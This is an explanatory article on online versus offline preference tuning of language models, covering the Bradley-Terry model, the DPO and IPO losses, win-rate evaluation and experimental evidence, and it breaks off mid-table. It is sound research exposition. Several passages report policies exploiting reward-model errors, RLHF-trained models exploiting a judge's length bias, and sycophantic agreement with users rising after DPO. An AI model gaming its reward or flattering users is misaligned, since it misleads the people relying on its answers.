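# Online and offline preference tuning of language models: what fresh responses add, what they cost, and whether to generate them selectively

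## How preference tuning works, and what "online" and "offline" mean

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the other less probable. Developers use comparisons because people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they would struggle to write a good one themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the stage as largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

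A developer can collect all the response pairs before training starts, which is offline training, or have the model write new ones while it trains, which is online training. Online training costs more, and researchers disagree about how much it adds and how often the model needs to write new responses.

### From a pretrained model to a tuned policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

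Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example responses, token by token, until its output reliably takes the form of an answer.

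Preference tuning starts from that SFT model. In the standard recipe, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the model and asks labellers which is better. This gives a set of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The developer can then train the policy in either of two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. The two methods are implemented very differently, but they share a model of human choice and an objective.

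### The Bradley-Terry model

The model of choice dates from 1952 and carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The developer fits the reward model by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

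Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change which responses the rewards predict people will choose. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Preference pairs therefore determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. If one prompt's best response scores 5 and another's scores 3, the pairs don't establish that the first is better. This matters for any procedure that ranks prompts by their rewards.

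The model also represents each response with a single number, so it cannot capture a cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### The objective and the policy that solves it

A policy trained only to raise its reward would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint:

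$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. One estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

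This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x)$$

Under the best policy, $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, divide the objective by $-\beta$, so that maximising it becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Inserting $Z(x)$ rewrites that average as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the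 constant cancels here too.

To illustrate the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises these to 98% and 0.60.

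Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. RLHF avoids computing it by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them, and adjusting the policy towards higher scores, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This form of RLHF is always online because it needs responses from the current policy.

### From the solution to the DPO loss

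Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It is a constant added to every reward for that prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores such constants. Substituting this expression for both rewards makes $Z(x)$ disappear and leaves the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the probability of the recorded choices yields the DPO loss for one pair:

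$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$, which measures how much training has raised its log-probability.

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model's log-probabilities are −45 for the preferred response and −50 for the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some updates, the policy's log-probabilities are −42 and −51. The preferred response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 1, so the gap between the log-ratios is 4. Multiplying the gap by $\beta$ gives 0.4, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = -\log 0.599 = 0.513$. If the gap were −4 instead, the loss would be 0.913. The gradient also gives more weight to larger errors, with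 a weight of $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$ when the gap is 4 and 0.60 when it is −4.

The loss depends only on the gap. A policy with log-probabilities of −48 and −57 has the same gap of 4, and so the same loss, even though the preferred response is now about twenty times less likely than at the start. Lambert reports that DPO training tends to lower both probabilities, and lowers the rejected response's probability more. The lost probability must go to other responses, and a fixed dataset has no labels for responses outside it.

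The match between DPO and RLHF is also a statement about ideal data. It needs enough pairs, and pairs with good coverage, meaning that they include the kinds of response a good policy would give. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a further weakness when the data are too clean. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model fits this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Small samples produce such certainty by accident: a response that people choose 80% of the time can easily win all of its few recorded comparisons. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the sigmoid with a fixed target for the gap:

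$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the pair above, with its gap of 4, has a loss of 1, as would a pair with a gap of 6. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss rises once the gap passes the target. Because the target is a margin over the reference model, a policy with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability.

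### The online DPO loop

Neither formula specifies who wrote the responses or when. DPO began as an offline method because it needs no sampling during training, but the same loss works on pairs that are a few seconds old. The online version is a loop:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score both with a reward model.
3. Label the higher-scoring response as preferred and the other as rejected.
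4. Compute the DPO loss on these pairs and update the policy.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

Experiments differ in how often they repeat the loop. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes through its whole set of 48,000 prompts before each return to step 1 and makes only a few such rounds, so by the end of a round the policy is training on responses from a noticeably older version of itself. Other experiments generate new responses for every batch. The choice of reference model also differs. *OPTune* replaces the frozen SFT model with the policy from the previous round, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the total distance from the starting point can keep growing over successive rounds.

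### Three distinctions behind two words

Strictly, "online" and "offline" refer only to whether responses are fresh or fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss, the same prompts and the same kinds of settings in both arms of their experiment, but drew responses from a fixed dataset in the offline arm and from the current policy in the online arm. Few other comparisons isolate the difference as cleanly, because two other things tend to change along with the freshness of the responses.

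Offline datasets differ in which model wrote the responses. DPO was designed for pairs sampled from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets instead, as Rafailov and colleagues did in 2023. Their summarisation pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training. Their dialogue pairs came from an unidentified large model, and they reduced the mismatch by first fine-tuning their own starting model on the preferred responses. Using responses from unrelated models has since become normal. According to Lambert, the preference data for Tülu 3 in 2024 combined some of the model's own responses with a larger pool from other models, while the data for Olmo 3 in 2025 took every preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Results from "offline" training on the starting model's own responses may not carry over to training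 on responses from other models.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training on-policy when the current policy wrote the responses and off-policy when an older version or another model did. It treats this as separate from the distinction between offline and online, which concerns whether the data are fixed. The two distinctions often match, but not always. For example, responses that a developer generates during training and replays much later are products of online training, but they are off-policy by the time the model learns from them.

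The source of the labels can change too, since someone or something has to decide which fresh response is better. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. A judge, a model that compares two responses directly, can do it at every training step. Online AI feedback, a method by Guo and colleagues described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), works this way. New labels from people or a judge can add information that the original dataset lacked. A reward model fitted to the original pairs adds no new judgements, because it scores fresh responses by extrapolating from the original judgements. Tang and colleagues stress that both arms of their experiment rely on the same set of human choices, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent acting in the world observes true rewards. Sharing these labels also makes any advantage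 for the online arm harder to explain.

| Set-up | Responses | Who wrote them | Who or what labels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summarisation | Fixed | A similar SFT model | People |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Fixed | An unknown large model | People |
| Olmo 3 preference data | Fixed | Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | The larger model's response counts as preferred |
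| Tang and colleagues, online arm | Fresh | The current policy | A model fitted to the original pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Fresh each round | The policy at the start of the round | A ready-made reward model |
| Guo and colleagues | Fresh each step | The current policy | A judge |

Rows at the top and bottom of the table differ in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues, for example, compare their models with Zephyr-7B-beta, which was trained offline on responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and other models. The training responses differ in how fresh they are, which models wrote them and where their labels came from, so freshness alone cannot explain the gap in results.

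### KL divergence as a budget

Comparing two methods also requires deciding when to stop training each one. As a policy trains, it moves further from the reference model, and its true quality first rises with that distance and then falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. A comparison at an arbitrary point could measure one method near its peak and the other past it. Tang and colleagues therefore plot quality against KL divergence from the SFT model for many checkpoints and compare the methods at equal divergence.

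Rafailov and colleagues had compared DPO with PPO in the same way on a task where the true reward was available, because a sentiment classifier could score every film review the policy wrote. They did 22 training runs with different penalty strengths and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps. They point out that a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence is not necessarily an improvement.

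The divergence budget does not account for money or time. Two policies at the same divergence may have needed very different amounts of computing, which Tang and colleagues deliberately leave out of their comparison. A method that performs better at equal divergence can therefore perform worse when both methods use the same amount of computing.

### Win rates

Outside such controlled tasks, nobody has the true reward, so most papers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. A win rate means little unless readers know the baseline and the judge. Tang and colleagues use a fixed "golden" policy as the baseline and a separate "golden" preference model as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the judge, and they found that the wording of its instructions could reverse a result. When GPT-4 compared DPO and PPO summaries,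 it preferred the DPO summary 47% of the time if the prompt asked only for the better summary, and 54% if the prompt also asked for the more concise one. Human raters preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time.

Some papers report figures that only resemble win rates. The "win score" of Chen and colleagues is 50 plus the percentage of prompts won minus the percentage lost. A model that wins on 55% of prompts and loses on 45% has a win score of 60.

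The best-known public version is AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the baseline responses and acts as judge. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the evaluated model's response being the better one. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to vary its length, and its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

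Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms: which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. This narrows the baseline model's range of win rates to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, it raises the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

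Scores remain sensitive to length after the correction. An older GPT-4 model's score differed by 13.8 points between the concise and verbose instructions before the correction, and by 12.2 points after it. The correction is especially relevant to preference tuning because the models that fell furthest in the corrected ranking were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

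## The case for training on the model's own fresh responses

A fixed dataset contains comparisons between responses that another model, or an older version of the same one, wrote. The policy in training may rarely write anything like them, and each update can move it further away. The argument for online training is that a policy learns most from judgements of its current responses, because users will get responses of that kind. The strongest version of this argument is that fresh sampling matters more than the loss function, the size of the model or the quality of the responses in the dataset. Most of the original evidence comes from two 2024 papers with authors at Google DeepMind.

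### Online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches in offline training. The model that wrote the dataset differs from the initial policy, and the policy then drifts from its starting point as it trains. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, narrows the initial mismatch but doesn't stop the later drift. Guo and colleagues checked that the initial mismatch exists in practice. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, assigned clearly lower probabilities to responses from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, than to its own.

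The method, online AI feedback, samples two responses from the current policy at every training step and uses a second language model to label which is better. It averages the labeller's judgments over both orderings of the pair, because such models tend to favour a response based on its position. The policy is then updated with an ordinary gradient step on the DPO loss, the IPO loss or the SLiC loss, which becomes zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. This step treats the two responses and the label as fixed data, so the gradient has the same form as in offline training.

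The policies were copies of PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The three tasks were summarising online posts (TL;DR) and responding to two sets of Anthropic dialogues, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. On TL;DR, with Gemini Pro as the judge, the offline DPO policy's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. The online policy kept improving and overtook the offline policy after 4,000 steps. The human evaluation used the best checkpoint from each run, so the offline run's late collapse does not explain the results below. Raters compared the responses and scored each from 1 to 5.

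| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

A four-way comparison on TL;DR tested online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF, a version of RLHF in which a model supplies the labels. Raters preferred the online DPO summary 58% of the time, the offline DPO summary 7%, the RLHF summary 6% and the RLAIF summary 3%, and called the rest ties. Online DPO produced longer summaries, which raters tend to reward. When Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length, online DPO still scored higher than the other methods at the same length.

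However, the two arms differed in their labellers as well as in freshness, since people had labelled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones. With smaller labellers, the advantage on TL;DR disappeared. Online DPO beat offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro, on 82% of prompts when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the policy trained on PaLM 2-XS labels 3.41, close to offline DPO's 3.46.

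PaLM 2-XS may judge summaries much less well than people do, so those runs don't show that fresh responses are worthless. In another experiment, with PaLM 2-S as the policy, online DPO using labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS still beat offline DPO on 59% of helpfulness prompts. But the headline figures measure the combined effect of fresh responses and a strong labeller, and the labeller seems to have contributed a lot. When another run kept the fresh responses but replaced the live labeller with the fixed reward model from the RLAIF run, the resulting model won on fewer than 30% of prompts against the version trained with the live labeller.

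### The same preferences on both sides

Tang and colleagues removed the difference in labels. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family to predict the original choices, then used it to relabel every pair. For the rest of the experiment, they treated the judgements of this "golden" preference model as the truth, in place of people's.

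The offline arm trains a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first fits a proxy preference model of the same size to those pairs, then uses it to label fresh responses from an identical policy. Win rates are measured on 2,048 prompts against a policy trained online with the golden model's own labels.

Tang and colleagues' tuning favoured the offline arm. They ran the online arm with a single group of settings, but varied the offline arm's learning rate, penalty strength and length of training, up to 20,000 steps instead of 4,000, and pooled the results. Both arms eventually over-optimised, but the online policies generally performed better at equal KL divergence from the SFT model and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. They then tested five possible explanations for this gap.

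### Wider coverage, or the right order

An online run generates many responses from a changing policy, so the online arm may have trained on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, including the proxy's labels, as a fixed dataset. Training on the batches in their original order reproduces the online run, because each update starts from the same parameters and uses the same data. They then shuffled the dataset. This kept the coverage the same, but the policy no longer trained on responses it had just generated.

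Offline training on the shuffled record did little better than offline training on the original pairs, except on the Chat Arena data. The range of responses alone therefore could not explain the online arm's lead, which also depended on training on each response while the policy was still likely to write it.

The match did not have to be exact. Light shuffling left quality at a given KL divergence about the same as in the online run, and only heavier shuffling lowered it. This result is the basis for using slightly outdated responses, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) later tested directly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model can lose older abilities as it learns a new task. Regenerating responses at every pass through the data substantially reduced this forgetting, while sampling them once from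 the initial policy did not prevent it.

### Better responses

Data from weak models does not seem to explain why offline training did worse. Tang and colleagues took the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, sampled two responses from it for every prompt, labelled them with the golden model and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the online policy.

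This contradicts the theory behind IPO, which predicts that offline training will improve on whichever policy wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suggest the prediction fails because the proof assumes the data could include any possible response, while a highly trained policy writes only a narrow range of them.

They also built datasets by pairing responses from different stages of the online run. When one response came from the policy at step 800 and the other from the policy at step 4,000, the two differed sharply in quality, but these pairs helped no more than pairs drawn entirely from step 4,000. Pairing the SFT model's responses with those from step 800 worked much better. So did the original dataset, which is close to the SFT model's own output because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on both responses of every pair. Offline training thus worked best when the starting policy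 would plausibly generate at least one response in each pair, in which case the first updates resemble those of an online run.

Work on newer models supports the claim about closeness. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared preference datasets for an 8-billion-parameter model and found that including responses from the model's own SFT checkpoint gave better results than using only other models' responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) also supports the view that better responses alone are not enough, since replacing the models that wrote its preference data with stronger ones brought no improvement. However, it found that a large difference in quality within each pair was critical to its gains from DPO, even though other models wrote both responses. Tang and colleagues had found contrast useless in data far from the policy, but that result may not extend to larger models or to pairs built deliberately for contrast.

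The benefit of training on a model's own responses also seems to depend on how much post-training the model has already had. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained Mistral-Base, a version of Mistral-7B with little post-training, and got a much higher length-controlled win rate with pairs from the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with pairs from the model itself. The models' own responses worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had extensive post-training.

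### Accuracy as a classifier

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier that picks whichever of two responses has the higher log-ratio. The proxy preference model classifies pairs with a separate output, and it was more accurate in the experiments, reaching 70% to 90% on its training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. If inaccurate classification limited the offline policies, policies that classify more accurately should also write better responses.

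Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a policy classifies preference pairs and how good its responses are. Among offline checkpoints, accuracy on the pairs did not predict the win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but classified the original pairs correctly less than half the time. Even on pairs of its own responses, no policy did significantly better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that as soon as a policy gets slightly better at ranking its current responses, it starts to write different ones, so the pairs keep changing during online training.

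This test concerns the policy's accuracy and doesn't settle whether the online arm also gains from the accuracy of the proxy, which labels every fresh pair. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that the online arm does gain from the proxy's accuracy in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They repeated the comparison on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with a golden reward model as the source of truth and a preference model the same size as the policy. Three rounds of online DPO reached an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

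They then kept the original responses but added the preference model's estimated probabilities to the labels, so that a pair might count as a 70% preference instead of a plain win. This raised the offline win rate to 68.0%, about halfway to the online result. Fresh responses may account for the other half, although the online arm also benefited from choosing the best and worst of several responses to each prompt.

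### The loss function

DPO and IPO train the model to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the other. Tang and colleagues tested whether this caused the gap between online and offline training by switching to a "best-of-2" loss, which only raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning does. Online training still did better, except on the Chat Arena data, where offline training did as well or slightly better.

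With this loss, however, which only raised the probability of responses, training on the shuffled record worked about as well as training online. Coverage was enough in this case, and order mattered only when the loss also lowered the probability of some responses.

*RL's Razor* (2025) separated the same two factors on tasks with measurable accuracy. It compared two methods that sample from the current policy with two offline methods. In each pair, one method learned from both good and bad responses and the other learned only from good ones. With or without bad responses, the on-policy methods matched the offline methods' performance on the new task while staying significantly closer to the starting model in KL divergence. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that online methods perform better at equal divergence.

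### Why preferred responses become less likely

Tang and colleagues also saw the fall in probability that Lambert reports for DPO. The preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely in every arm, and the fall was largest in the offline arm, the only one trained on those responses. An offline policy can still improve when this happens, but only indirectly, because its data has no labels for the responses that become more likely instead. An online policy soon samples those responses and gets labels for them.

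Later work confirmed this fall in the probability of preferred responses, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten randomly chosen preferred summaries from TL;DR during DPO training, and the probability of all ten fell steadily.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the problem to rejected responses that were already unlikely before training. Suppose a model uses raw scores to compute probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% for three tokens, A, B and C. A gradient step that makes C less likely lowers C's score and raises each of the other scores in proportion to that token's current probability, so A's score rises most. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 78%, 22% and 0.2%. B loses more than seven percentage points to A, although C loses less than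 one. If the step makes A less likely instead, A falls to 57% and B rises to 42%.

Rejected responses from another model are often like C in this example. Lowering their probability accomplishes little and concentrates probability on whatever the policy already favoured, which researchers call the squeezing effect. Rejected responses from the current policy are more often like A, and lowering their probability frees probability for alternatives. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) applies the same reasoning to offline training by weakening the penalty on a rejected response only when it has become very unlikely.

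Squeezing is probably only part of the reason the preferred response loses probability. The example leaves out the upward push on the preferred response. *Unintentional Unalignment* proves that in a simple linear model with one-token responses, the preferred response can never lose probability when this push is combined with the downward push on the rejected response. The paper attributes the fall in real models to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

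### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy model to supply the labels. For each size, they compared each method's near-best result, the 90th percentile of all its runs, with that of online training. On two of three tasks, larger policies closed much of the gap between the shuffled record and online training, so coverage explained more of the online advantage as the policies grew.

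The gap between online training and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but more slowly. Three sizes are too few to tell whether it would close. The larger policies trained for fewer steps and with smaller batches, and the proxy stayed at 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise the peak of online training, which would widen the gap again.

### Where the advantage was small

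The Chat Arena data was an exception in nearly every test. Online training's lead at the peak was smaller there than on summarisation or helpfulness, and training on the shuffled record nearly matched it. Offline training did at least as well as online training with the best-of-2 loss, and the two performed similarly with 3-billion-parameter policies. The online lead was also smaller on the harmlessness data, where policies needed fewer steps to learn the task. Tang and colleagues did not establish why these datasets differ.

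In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) suspected that the type of task was responsible, since Chat Arena contains general questions from the public. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, once on its own responses and once on other models' responses to the same prompts, and used the same reward model to label both sets. Compared with training on the other models' responses, training on the model's own responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.7 points for mathematics and 7.0 for coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points for creative writing and 3.3 for personal recommendations.

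Over all prompts, the policy trained on the model's own responses scored 27.3%, the policy trained on the others scored 27.9%, and a policy trained on an equal mixture scored 29.4%. The pattern could explain the Chat Arena exception, but Li and Khashabi did not train on Chat Arena data. They also sampled the model's own responses only once, before training, so their results measure the effect of who wrote the responses. An online run that kept generating new ones might have done better.

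### Evidence from newer models

The experiments of Tang and colleagues isolate the effect of fresh responses well, but in an artificial setting. A model supplied the preferences, and the proxy trained to imitate it came from the same T5 family, so the proxy may have predicted those preferences more easily than a reward model predicts people's. The policies came from an older generation of models and were small even for 2024. Tang and colleagues caution that state-of-the-art models might behave differently.

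The most serious qualification since then is that online training's advantage depends on how accurate the labels are. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in their dataset, online DPO still beat offline DPO, with average win rates of 54.4% and 49.1%, respectively. When they flipped 45%, the offline policy's win rate fell to 37.6% and the online policy's to 11.3%. At that noise level, online training got worse with each round because every round relied on the same faulty preference model.

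Online training has also done worse than offline training when no noise was deliberately added. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO. Offline training raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online training with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's errors. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) likewise found that Qwen2.5-3B did consistently better offline when a weak model supplied the labels, and notes that the fresh responses differed from those the labeller had trained on. These results agree with Guo and colleagues' runs with small labellers in showing that fresh responses help only if the labeller can judge them.

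The evidence on forgetting is mixed too. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output probabilities, and varied both the learning rate and the source of the responses. The learning rate affected forgetting more than the source did. At the same learning rate, training on the model's own responses usually caused slightly more forgetting, the opposite of what *Retaining by Doing* would suggest. The result may not carry over to preference pairs, because distillation gives the model a target for every token, but it shows that comparing sources at a single learning rate can be misleading.

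Most researchers still expect online training to do better when computing is plentiful. *Humanline* (2025) describes a consensus in recent work that online training has a higher performance ceiling but needs more computing, takes longer and is less stable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that learners that sample only from the starting policy can need far more data than learners that keep sampling from the current one. Developers have not settled on one approach. For the DPO stage of two open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) used only online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and a combination of offline and online pairs for the 70-billion-parameter one.

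## The case for fixed datasets

A model learns little from comparing its own responses if all of them are poor. A developer who fixes the dataset in advance can include responses that the model would rarely write, taken from people or stronger models, and can check them before training. On this view, the quality of the pairs matters more than their freshness, and a weak model that generates its own pairs uses compute to produce worse data.

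### Practical advantages

With stored pairs, developers don't have to run a copy of the model to generate responses during training, or a judge to label them. They can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and reuse them, and compare two learning rates on exactly the same data.

A fixed dataset also leaves time for human labels, because a developer can wait weeks for expert annotators. When Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model online, it went through 948 steps in under 12 hours, with 256 prompts per step and 12 responses per prompt. To keep up, human annotators would have had to judge 3,072 responses about every 45 seconds.

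Other researchers can inspect a published dataset and trace faults to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later training. The preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs that set a strong model's response against a weak one's, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone. Reusing a dataset can also spread its faults. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, adopted the Olmo 3 recipe with about 150,000 preference pairs.

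Researchers may also have blamed fixed data for faults in the loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that most comparisons favouring online training used DPO or close relatives. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if these losses improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, they must make it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Their replacement, EXPO, gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO, so offline training evidently had room to improve. But those are comparisons between offline losses, and in Tang and colleagues' experiment the online lead mostly persisted when the loss changed.

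### Two rounds of training in every order

The most direct evidence that a model's own responses can be the worse choice comes from *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models for two rounds of DPO, using either off-policy or on-policy pairs in each round, and tested all four combinations.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses from many models. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts at the start of the round. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

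| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
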